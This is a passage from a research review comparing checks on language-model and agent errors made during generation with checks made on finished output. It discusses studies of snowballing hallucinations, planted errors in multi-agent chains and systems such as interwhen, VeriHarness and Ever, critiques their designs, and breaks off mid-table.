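where $p_M$ and $p_O$ are the probabilities that the writing model and the larger model assign to it. Wherever the writing model badly underrated the larger model's preferred token, the software adjusted the writing model's probabilities for a couple of tokens. It reduced the spread of $\delta$ across the candidates but kept its average the same, so as not to pass on the larger model's answer. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% across six models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%.

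Chakrabarti describes this as a ceiling, because it requires a stronger model at every step and uses the setting that turned out best for each model. Four of the six models contributed only about 20 answers each. It is also an imperfect test of snowballing, because the software intervened on 16 to 48 of the roughly 256 tokens in an answer, so it steered the later claims directly as well as changing what came before them.

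A narrower version adjusted only the tokens between one false claim and the next, and prevented 21 to 60% of the second false claims. But Chakrabarti applied it only where the second claim had already been false. In the table's last row, half of the claims after a false one were supported, so generating the text again without any adjustment might also have produced a supported claim in many of these cases.

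Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, and a high value suggests that the model is guessing. It was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in an answer. A checker that relies on it would therefore miss more of the follow-on claims, which were also almost four times as numerous. The model may become more confident after making a false claim. Alternatively, most of the 25 comparison answers, which the model wrote from scratch without the first error, may never have mentioned the follow-on claim, and semantic entropy is low in that case too.

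These results cover only English factual prose by open-weight models with thinking turned off. The relative risks cover models only up to 8 billion parameters, and nobody checked Claude's labels by hand.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found almost no snowballing in biographies by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Accuracy fell with length, from 94.5% of facts in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. To test whether early errors caused this, they falsified the first sentence, for example by changing a date of birth, and had the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence went from 92.0% to 91.5%, and that of everything after the first sentence went from 90.8% to 91.2%. They favor the explanation that a model gives its most reliable facts first and then runs out of reliable ones. Running out of reliable facts could also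 cause some of the degradation that Chakrabarti measured.

Changing the text directly gives better evidence about what causes later mistakes than a correlation between neighbouring claims does. But the results of changing a birth date in a biography may not apply to a company's financial report, because little else in a biography depends on the exact day someone was born, while a company's profit depends directly on its costs.

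### Errors in long calculations

In calculations, each step depends much more on earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to short words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Accuracy fell over successive turns, so the researchers replaced the record of earlier answers with one in which a chosen share of the answers were wrong. They then tested whether the model could correctly add the number for turn 100 to whatever total the record showed.

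The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the new addition wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the effect, because a correct addition to a wrong total counted as a success. Larger models did better with a long record, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters did worse when it contained errors.

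Earlier mistakes did not make Qwen3 models more likely to err when thinking was turned on, even if every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training had rewarded these models for correct answers over likely continuations. It is also possible that the models ignored their previous answers, since their reasoning did not refer to them. When thinking was off, showing a model only the last few turns helped. Telling it to recheck its previous total gave mixed results and used many tokens.

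In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that thinking doesn't always prevent this problem. They gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution and told them to verify it before solving the problem themselves. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B solved 65% without a draft and 41% with one. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the 2024 problems and from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 problems. Explicitly telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most of the tasks. A failed attempt at the same problem may be harder to ignore than a list of old totals.

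A simple value is easier to correct than a line of reasoning. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a long list of records and number each one. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's own history, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps, even though the wrong number remained in the text. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that such a reminder may not be enough to correct a wrong line of reasoning, and that deleting the reasoning is safer.

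### Models that repair their own mistakes

An early check gains little if the model would have repaired the error anyway. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that models had got right, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high, because in a random sample from that set human annotators counted 24% where the automatic labels gave 44%. A model trained for reasoning did slightly worse on the grade-school problems (5.1%) but much better on the other two sets (2.7% and 16.8%).

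In the same experiments, errors a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. Part of the reason is that an early error can affect more steps.

A model can recover from a mistake without openly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of four open models. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 42.7% of them on grade-school problems and 81.9% on harder ones. The other three models, derived from DeepSeek-R1, rarely did so, but in 55 to 78% of the grade-school cases they gave the right final answer with the error still in their reasoning. In these cases, a checker would have been correct to flag the error, but stopping the model would not have improved the answer.

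Experiments that plant errors probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. Models often make mistakes where a problem is too hard for them, but an experimenter can plant an error anywhere. When Phan and colleagues did not alter the reasoning, it seldom reached a wrong result, but when it did, the final answer was right in at most about one in nine of those cases.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that the four open models it tested mostly failed to detect their errors while writing, which is the likely obstacle to correcting them early. Even when the error's location was known, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so flagging an error early and accurately does not guarantee that the model will fix it.

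### What early repair can save

Checking early prevents further errors only if later text relies on the faulty claim and the model would not have corrected it on its own. Calculations that build on earlier results often meet both conditions, especially when the task is hard for the model. Lists of loosely related facts usually don't meet the first condition. Early checking therefore helps most when an error occurs near the start of a long chain of dependent steps.

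Even when one mistake has led to others, checking a text after generation can work as well as checking during it, provided the model rewrites everything from the first error onwards. Editing the false claims one by one is more likely to leave errors, because the checker has to catch every consequence of the original mistake as well as the mistake itself.

The errors that follow from a mistake can also make it easier to detect. A checker has to establish that 9677 is prime to reject GPT-4's opening "no", but it only has to multiply 13 by 745 to reject the justification. If a checker catches each false claim 60% of the time and its misses are independent, it will catch at least one of three linked false claims 94% of the time. But real misses may not be independent. A profit of €5 million is consistent with costs of €7 million, so a checker that looks for contradictions would pass both figures,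 and the semantic entropy results suggest that a model's own uncertainty is a weaker sign of error after the first mistake.

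## Whether a mistake is easier to find early or late

GPT-4's false multiplication made its wrong answer about 9677 easier to catch, but text that follows a mistake can also make it harder to catch. Suppose a second model receives the company report, which gives costs of €7 million instead of €9 million, and reports a profit margin of 42% without stating the costs. A third model then summarizes this as "an exceptionally profitable year". Anyone with the accounts can refute the cost figure by reading one line, but to refute the margin they need two lines and a division, which gives 25%. They can hardly refute the third model's phrase, because the accounts do not define "exceptionally".

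Propagation and detectability are different. Propagation is the extent to which later statements inherit an error, as when a model builds on its own mistake within one response. Detectability is the chance that a particular checker, with the information it has, will flag the error. Propagation leaves more to repair later, but an error may never be repaired if it becomes harder to detect. Some errors become easier to detect as they spread, so a late check may be the first that can find them.

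### How later steps hide an error

Software testers call it "failed error propagation" when a fault makes a value inside a program wrong but leaves the output right. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A line that should add 2 to a number multiplies it by 3 instead, and a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. When the input is 5, the faulty program gets 15 and the correct one gets 7. Both leave a remainder of 3, so a test of the output passes. When the input is 4, the values are 12 and 6, the remainders are 0 and 2, and the test fails. A check between the two lines would catch the fault with either input.

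They found no such masking in 386 real faults from Java projects when they tested one method at a time. With 132 faults in a complete program, where more code lies between the fault and the output, the masking rate was 11.4%. They recommend checking intermediate steps when testing a whole system.

A step that destroys more information is more likely to hide an error. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes a measure of this loss called squeeziness. For a function $f$ that turns inputs $I$ into outputs $O$, it is

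$$S(f) = H(I) - H(O)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. If the input is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7, it takes 3 bits to specify. Its remainder after division by 4 takes only 2, so that step loses 1 bit. Clark and Hierons found a strong correlation between squeeziness and the masking of faults. Reducing a set of accounts to "an exceptionally profitable year" loses far more than 1 bit.

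A masked fault in a program does no harm in that run because the output is still right, whereas the phrase about the profitable year still misleads shareholders. A program also overwrites the wrong value, but a model writing a single text leaves the wrong sentence in place, so a post hoc checker can still compare the second sentence of the company report with the accounts. Errors become hidden mainly where a later stage replaces the text, or where the checker is given an answer without the reasoning behind it.

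### Four agents and 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of agents in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text and replaces it with its own. A Researcher extracts figures from companies' financial filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks it for internal consistency. Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions and planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output, two or three per question. They changed amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

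In the first experiment, two checkers examined the text at each stage but corrected nothing. One was GPT-4o, which had no source documents and had to judge whether a claim looked suspicious. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with reference values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o flagged | Program flagged | At least one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
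| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first handoff, where raw figures become calculations. It hardly changed at the last one, because the Reviewer edits the text without transforming it.

A later experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three versions of the chain. The first had no checks. In the second, a program checked the numbers in the Reviewer's text. In the third, the same program checked the text at every handoff and attached corrections for the next agent.

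| | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The quality rating was 0.51 lower with checks at every handoff than with the end check. Only one of the program's 266 interventions rejected a correct value, so false alarms cannot explain the difference. In 87 of the 266, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower rating to these gaps. They note that the rater scored internal consistency and had no access to the facts, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

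The size of the fall is uncertain. Reports that went through the end check scored 0.28 higher than unchecked reports, even though the check changed nothing in the text. Scores apparently vary by that much between runs of the same chain, and the fall was only 0.23 when measured against the unchecked reports.

### What else changed along with the timing

Singh and Pawar conclude that "[w]hen you verify matters more than whether you verify." Their comparison cannot establish this, because the end check ran after the last agent and nobody acted on what it found. The small difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is therefore probably due to chance. A fair test would give the end check's findings to a model for one more draft, which the experiment did not do.

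That extra draft might have removed many errors. The survival rate appears to count the planted errors whose false number a program could still find, to within 2%, in the final report. If so, the errors counted as surviving were still numbers, which a checker with the right values should be able to catch. An error reworded as a phrase about a good year, without the number, would have counted as gone.

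The checking program also had an unusual amount of information. In the first experiment, it compared each text with the dataset's answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's output from before the errors were added. The checks at the handoffs also used reference values. A company that needs a Researcher is less likely to have all of these correct figures already. Four other models, judging the Researcher's figures by plausibility alone, found between 51.4% and 87.0% of the errors. They did better on percentages than on amounts of money, presumably because adding 12 percentage points to a growth rate looks odder than adding 15% to a large company's costs.

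Singh and Pawar report that 89.3% of errors escape at the last handoff, but most of the errors they count as escaping were already gone by then. They got the figure by subtracting the third check's detection rate, 10.7%, from 100%. That rate is a share of all 346 errors, but the earlier checks had already acted, and only 24.6% of the errors, or about 85, were still in the Writer's text. If the third check's 37 detections were all among those 85, it caught more than 40% of them.

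The three checks also overlapped more than the paper's model assumes. Of all errors, 23.1% got past every check, whereas Singh and Pawar predict 10.6% by multiplying the three escape rates. The first check alone caught 75.4% of errors, and the three together caught 76.9%. An error that the program failed to match at the first handoff, perhaps because of how the number was written, usually got past it later too.

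The first experiment gives better evidence on detectability because no checks removed errors along the way, and the program still flagged 67.1% of them in the final text. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, but this may exaggerate how much harder the errors became to detect, since some may have dropped out of the text. In the later experiment's unchecked chain, the share of errors still present fell from 96.8% in the Researcher's text to 60.7% in the final one, as agents left figures out. If the first chain lost errors at the same rate, GPT-4o flagged about 74% of those present at the start and 84% of those present at the end. The comparison is rough because the two chains used different models, and GPT-4o may have flagged some conclusions whose original figure had disappeared.

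The experiment shows that correcting figures at handoffs, when the right values are available, removes most planted errors from the final report. It doesn't show how much of that effect comes from making the corrections early.

### How later steps expose an error

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a coding agent that had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message, and the agent went on to write every page in the wrong folder. No command's result revealed the mistake until step 23, when the agent tried to record its work with git, a program that tracks versions of files, and git reported that the folder was not a repository.

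One study examined 1,184 failed agent runs. In the median run, the agent made the decisive mistake at about step 7, passed the point after which it never recovered at about step 12, and showed the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. Although these agents never recovered after that second point, a system that restored an earlier checkpoint might still have saved the run.

To test whether a monitor could have noticed mistakes sooner, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. Its recall was 18.2% when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for mistakes where the agent had ignored a requirement, but only from 38% to 42% for problems caused by the computing environment. They call the first kind specification-relative, because a checker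 needs the task's requirements to detect it, and the second self-revealing, because the agent's behaviour reveals it. Errors are thus hard to detect early partly because the monitor lacks information that a designer could supply.

Some evidence of a mistake appears only after the mistake is made. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of those runs the evidence was already there when the mistake occurred, but in the other 36 it appeared afterwards, too late for a check at the moment of the mistake. No agent acted on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs, so such evidence helps only if something is checking for it. No human checked the annotations.

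How much evidence of a mistake appears later depends on the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that made a mistake while repairing software still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for agents that made one while doing other work through a computer terminal. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which are more informative in software repair. In 84.1% of failed runs across the two settings, the final step looked correct by itself, so a late checker has to examine more than the end of the record.

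They also report that models judge whether a run failed much more easily than they find its first mistake. The best judges located the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. When judging only whether a run failed, the highest F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 69.9% and 88.2%. But failures were so common in the test sets that calling every run a failure would score about 67.5% and 85.7%. These results are therefore weak evidence that a complete record makes failure easy to recognise.

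Agents that can run tests on their own finished work do better. According to *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), when such a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time on average across ten agents. The agents' accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, although the checks missed many errors.

### What a finished output offers a checker

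A checker with the whole text can compare any part with any other, and the text with other attempts at the same task. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that disagreements between candidate solutions strongly indicate where the errors are. This helps because models often overlook mistakes but can identify them when given their location.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such comparisons. A model makes ten complete attempts at a task, such as writing a financial memo or a spreadsheet. The same model then checks them, with access to the source files but not the reference answers. Two copies work separately. The disagreement resolver looks for claims on which the attempts differ and seeks evidence to decide between them. The consensus challenger tries to refute claims that all the attempts share and looks for requirements they all missed.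 A third copy receives both sets of findings, but not the conversations that produced them, and then chooses the best attempt and revises it.

In the paper's worked example, the task is to report a company's revenue. Two attempts give $100 million, from a draft of the accounts, and a third gives $120 million, from the final version. The resolver establishes that the final version replaced the draft, and the challenger finds that the source uses euros, not dollars. The revised report gives €120 million, which none of the attempts gave.

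Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims by Claude Opus 4.8 in banking, legal and consulting tasks. When all ten of the model's attempts agreed, the shared answer was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in 47%, so a majority vote would have discarded many correct answers.

Across five sets of office and programming tasks, choosing one of ten attempts raised the average score from 47.2 to 51.6 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 53.7 with Claude Opus 4.8. Revising the chosen attempt raised the scores further, to 53.4 and 56.1. A simpler checker that had the same tools and also selected and revised attempts scored 50.7 and 53.1. With Opus, the system scored 54.3 with only the resolver and 52.6 with only the challenger.

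Comparison helps much less when the attempts agree. On the banking, legal and consulting tasks, selection with Opus gained 6.1 points when the ten attempts gave different answers and 0.6 when they gave the same one. The challenger never refuted a claim that every attempt had right, but it failed to refute some errors that all the attempts shared. In about 70% of those cases, it checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step.

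VeriHarness makes a good case for checking finished work, but Zhang and colleagues compared it only with other methods that check finished work. They did not test whether the same model, with the same tools and amount of computation, would have done better by making fewer attempts and checking each one along the way. A checker that runs during generation can also consult source files. It could compare several unfinished attempts too, though this would be harder because they may reach the same question at different points.

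A late checker also doesn't have to continue the text, so it can attend to checking alone. The evidence that this helps is thin. VeriHarness scored 0.8 points lower with Opus when one copy did both the resolver's and the challenger's work, but that compares two kinds of checking, not checking alone with checking while writing. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviewing in a fresh session, with only the finished piece, gave an F1 score of 28.6%. A single review in the session that had produced the piece scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse, and a second review there scored 21.7%. Each method found fewer than 30% of the errors.

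### Telling the two kinds apart

The best time to check for an error depends on when the checker has the information it needs to recognise the error, and on whether the next step will preserve that information. If the checker already has the information and the next step will discard it, the check should come before that step. If the evidence will appear only later, and the faulty text will still be there to correct, a later check is more likely to succeed. When the evidence is available throughout and the text stays in place, an early or late check can find the error, and the choice depends on how far the error would spread and the resources each check requires.

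The false costs in the company report are easier to find before the report goes to a model that writes a letter to shareholders. At that stage, a checker can compare the plain figure in the report with the accounts in seconds. The letter may contain only a reference to an exceptionally profitable year, so the check should come before the handoff.

Suppose a model writes a program that sorts a company's orders by date, and assumes that the month comes first. The program reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, although the company meant 3 April. The code is valid, and a checker that sees only the code can't determine which date format the company uses. When someone runs the finished program on the real orders, it reaches 25/04/2026 and stops, because there is no 25th month. The model can then correct the faulty line and run the program again. But if every order fell in the first twelve days of a month,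 the program would finish without an error and put the orders in the wrong sequence. A checker that knew the company's date format could have flagged the line as soon as the model wrote it.

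## Experiments with checks during generation

A checker can follow the company report one sentence at a time. A reasoning model's output is harder to follow because the model may write thousands of tokens of guesses, corrections and repetitions before it answers, and the values worth checking are spread among them. The system in *interwhen*, by researchers at Microsoft Research and three universities, uses a copy of the model to get these values.

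### Checking a copy of the reasoning

While the model reasons, the software counts line breaks. After a set number, it copies the request and everything the model has written, then adds to the copy a marker that ends the thinking stage and an instruction to state the results so far in a fixed format. The model fills in this format, which takes about 20 tokens for a short arithmetic puzzle and 300 for a maze, and a program checks the results against the rules of the task. Meanwhile, the model keeps reasoning in the original text, so a check that passes causes no delay. If a check fails, the software stops the original generation, discards everything written there after the copying point, adds a description of the error and lets the model continue. The software allows five corrections and returns "No solution" after a sixth failure.

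In one of the paper's example mazes, rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left, starting at 0. The task is to count the right turns on the path from the start at row 3, column 5 to the exit at row 1, column 1. The path goes down to row 5, turns towards the left edge of the page, and later turns up towards the exit. Someone walking down the page has its left edge on their right, so both turns are right turns and the answer is two.

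Suppose the model counts the first turn as a left turn. At the next copying point, the copy lists each move with its squares, its direction, the kind of turn and a running count. The software stores the maze as a grid, so it can confirm that the moves from (3, 5) to (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 4) hit no wall. It also works out that a change from down to left is a right turn, so the third step fails. The software then adds a note, worded as if the model had written it, that step 3 contains an error and the path needs retracing. The wrong turn stays in the text because the software removes only what came after the copying point, so the model has to correct the count itself. Once a copy traces the whole path correctly, the software ends the reasoning early, inserts the confirmed number of turns and prompts the model for the answer.

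If the reasoning ends on its own, the model must write out its path in the fixed format, and the program checks it again. On questions about where the exit lies relative to the start, the program can simply send the model a message that its answer is wrong. The published results therefore combine the effects of checks during and after the reasoning, and the paper does not report how much each contributed.

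### Results with two models

The main experiments used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-30B and QwQ-32B. The tasks were mazes, questions about the positions of objects on a map, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and writing programs and specifications in the language Lean.

The tables give the percentage of correct answers. In "judge and retry", the model writes a complete answer, a copy of the same model criticizes it, and the model revises it, for up to four rounds. In the best-of-2 and best-of-4 columns, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes perfect selection. The last column gives interwhen's token use, including tokens used by the copies, as a percentage of the model's use without checks. On the same scale, best-of-2 used about 200% and best-of-4 about 400%.

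| Qwen3-30B | No check | Judge and retry | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | interwhen | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 88.5 | 88.9 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 133 |
| Maps | 74.7 | 73.9 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 153 |
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 62 |
| Hardest logic puzzles | 79.2 | 72.9 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 103 |
| Lean programs | 56.1 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 134 |
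| Lean specifications | 25.4 | 25.9 | 33.9 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 127 |

| QwQ-32B | No check | Judge and retry | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | interwhen | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 85.8 | 80.7 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 87.8 | 133 |
| Maps | 74.9 | 63.2 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 156 |
| Game of 24 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 93.9 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 94 |
| Hardest logic puzzles | 19.3 | 18.8 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 26.0 | 88 |
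| Lean programs | 56.1 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 | 114 |
| Lean specifications | 37.6 | 34.9 | 40.2 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 187 |

On mazes, interwhen with Qwen3-30B did better than always choosing the best of four attempts and used a third as many tokens, but with QwQ-32B it did worse than always choosing the better of two.

Only a check during generation can produce the saving on the Game of 24. A program can immediately confirm that an expression uses the four numbers and equals 24, so the software stops the model as soon as a copy of it states a correct expression. A check after generation could run only once the model had finished reconsidering an answer it already had.

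On every task and with both models, interwhen beat judge and retry. Both methods respond to a failed check with feedback, but they differ in their checkers as well as their timing, so these results can't show how much of interwhen's advantage comes from checking early. Judge and retry relies on the model's own judgement, whereas interwhen uses exact rules, logic solvers and the Lean compiler. With Qwen3-30B on the hardest logic puzzles, that judgement was so poor that accuracy was lower than with no check at all.

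The logic puzzles allow a fairer comparison because the solver that interwhen uses can also test a finished solution against every clue, and so can pick a correct solution whenever either of two attempts produces one. The best-of-2 score is therefore roughly what a post hoc check with the same solver would achieve. This check would not have to double the token use, because a second attempt is needed only when the first fails. With Qwen3-30B, 20.8% of first attempts at the hardest puzzles failed, so the check would use about 121% of the baseline tokens if all attempts were equally long, and more if failed attempts are longer, as they may well be. It would solve 94.3% of the puzzles, compared with 89.6% for interwhen, which used 103% of the baseline tokens. The two methods still differ in how they respond to a failure, since the post hoc check starts a new attempt and interwhen continues from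 the existing text.

### Why interwhen did so well on mazes

According to *interwhen*, checking intermediate results helps most when it tests something that the final check does not. In a maze, the program checks every move and turn, while the final check covers only the chosen answer. The map questions are similar. In the other tasks, the program applies the same test to partial and finished results, and choosing among several attempts often works better.

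This explanation is plausible, because a wrong path can happen to have the right number of turns, but there is little evidence for it. Only two tasks are of the first kind, both from the same benchmark, and QwQ-32B's results on mazes don't fit the explanation.

The two kinds of task also differ in how often separate attempts fail together. If Qwen3-30B's failures on mazes were independent, two attempts would both fail in $0.115^2$, or 1.3%, of cases, but both failed in 9.6%. On the hardest logic puzzles, independence would give 4.3%, and the actual rate was 5.7%. When the model fails a maze, it usually fails it again, so choosing among attempts can't help much, however good the checker is.

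The model may fail repeatedly in this way partly because it misunderstands the question. In a further experiment, a longer prompt defined right and left turns, explained the directions and gave worked examples in a fixed format. Without any checking, this prompt raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on mazes from 88.5% to 95.5%, which is most of the gain that interwhen achieved, and on maps from 74.7% to 83.3%. Some of interwhen's error messages include similar explanations, such as that an object to the northeast does not count as being to the north. Part of interwhen's advantage on these tasks may therefore come from telling the model what the question means.

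The same experiment comes closest to a test of timing with *interwhen*'s own rules. An earlier version of *interwhen* used a prompt that asked for formatted steps instead of making copies, but the model tended to write those steps only after it had finished reasoning. Checking and correcting them at that point brought accuracy to 98.7% on mazes and 86.1% on maps, compared with 98.6% and 87.5% for the version that made copies during the reasoning. Late checks therefore did about as well as early ones, although the two versions also used different prompts.

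### Equations tested as they appear

Elimelech and colleagues check mathematical reasoning without a copy of the model. Their software scans the text for finished equations and splits a chain such as $a = b = c$ into $a = b$ and $b = c$. It skips definitions and equations to be solved, such as $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$, because these aren't claims that two expressions are always equal. An algebra program then substitutes sample numbers for the symbols. If a model writes $2(x+3) = 2x + 3$, for example, setting $x$ to 1 gives 8 on the left and 5 on the right, so the check fails. If the program can't evaluate an equation in time, the model continues generating without interruption.

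They gave three open models 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each, with and without these checks.

| | Correct, no check | Correct, with checks | Answers flagged | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53–55% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41–42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 6.0 points |

Answers became 6 to 7% longer, mostly because the models reworked the faulty steps. Rollbacks discarded only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average because the checks were quick. Accuracy did not measurably change in answers without a flag.

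The last column measures the benefit by comparing answers flagged during generation with unchecked answers that the detector flagged when replayed on them. The two conditions are identical until the first flag, so whether an answer is flagged can't depend on the correction that follows, and both groups should contain equally hard problems. Comparing flagged answers with unflagged ones would be misleading, because models make more errors on harder problems. For Qwen3-30B, a gain of 10.2 points in about 54% of answers comes to 5.5 points overall, close to the measured gain of 5.6.

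Many of the flagged answers didn't need correcting. The detector flagged at most 72% of any model's wrong answers, and 37.6% of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers were wrong, so at most 27% of its answers were both wrong and flagged. But the detector flagged at least 53% of its answers. At least about half of the flagged answers must therefore have been right, either because the model later repaired the equation or because the equation held under the problem's assumptions.

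The experiment also can't show how much of the gain comes from what the checker found, because no condition inserted a note without a finding. The inserted note begins with "Wait", a word that other researchers have used to make models reason for longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the model solved in some but not all of four unchecked attempts. Retrying after an answer fails a post hoc check would also have a good chance of solving such problems.

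The experiment didn't include a condition that repaired finished answers with the same checker, but one would be easy to add. The software would let the model finish, cut the answer off after the first failed equation, insert the same note and have the model continue. Apart from a few tokens of lag, the model would continue from the same text as in the live version, so this version should be right equally often and differ only in how many tokens it generates. Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers averaged 3,320 tokens, so if the first flag typically came halfway through, waiting would waste about 1,660 tokens in just over half of the answers.

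### Correcting each sentence before the next

*Ever*, from 2023, is an early system that checks prose as the model writes it. After each sentence, the model lists the facts in it, such as dates and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It answers the questions from its own knowledge or from search results. If the evidence contradicts a fact, the model corrects it. If there is no evidence either way, the model rewrites the sentence. If the new version still lacks support, the system marks it "not sure".

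In biographies written by GPT-3.5, 71.8% of facts were supported without correction, 74.3% with RARR, which revises the finished text, and 94.5% with Ever. Both systems used Google search. The Ever paper attributes its system's advantage to stopping errors before they lead to others, but this probably explains little of the 20-point gap. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found almost no such snowballing in biographies, although they tested a newer model. The two systems also edit differently, since RARR rejects large changes and Ever may rewrite whole sentences.

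Without a search engine, the gap was much smaller. With Llama 65B, Ever scored 72.9% and Chain-of-Verification, which checks a complete draft, scored 71.4%. The 71.4% comes from the earlier Chain-of-Verification paper, not from a new run under the same conditions.

*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) describes a more recent system that checks only the sentences about which the model seems unsure. The system measures uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. A second copy of the model judges roughly the most uncertain quarter of sentences. If it rejects a sentence, the software returns to a checkpoint and adds the second copy's comments. The software also lowers the probability of the tokens the model chose before, because models often repeat a mistake even after feedback. After four rejections in a row, it accepts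 the next attempt regardless.

Checking during generation with Once-More raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 26.7% to 36.7%. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites a complete answer, reached 28.8%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the two methods differ by between two and three problems. On a larger set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 48.0% with no check, 49.2% with Self-Refine and 55.6% with Once-More.

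Both methods used the same model as the judge, which makes this a better comparison than most. But Once-More also lowers the probability of rejected tokens, which Self-Refine doesn't do. When Gao and colleagues removed that feature, Once-More scored 33.3% on the competition and 51.5% on the science questions. So most of its advantage over Self-Refine on the science questions depended on how it responded to a failed check.

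Changing the judge also had a large effect. With the small Qwen3-4B as the writer, Once-More solved 16.7% of the competition problems when Qwen3-4B was also the judge and 33.3% when Qwen3-14B was the judge. This difference is larger than any between Once-More and Self-Refine on this test.

In another experiment, they varied how much text the model writes before each check, from 1 sentence to 128. Accuracy on the science questions was about 56% for units of up to four sentences and about 50% for units of 32 or more. On the mathematics problems, it fell from 36.6% with single sentences to 26.7% with 128, the same as with no check. The published algorithm never checks the first unit, so an answer that fits within 128 sentences gets no check at the longest setting. That setting therefore provides little evidence about how well a check on the finished answer would work.

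### Studies that come close to isolating timing

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied agents that operate websites and desktop software. They had a model judge the agent's work either every five steps or only at the end. They repeated the comparison with an improved judge, which writes down what success should look like before examining what the agent did.

| Tasks completed | Check at the end | Check every five steps |
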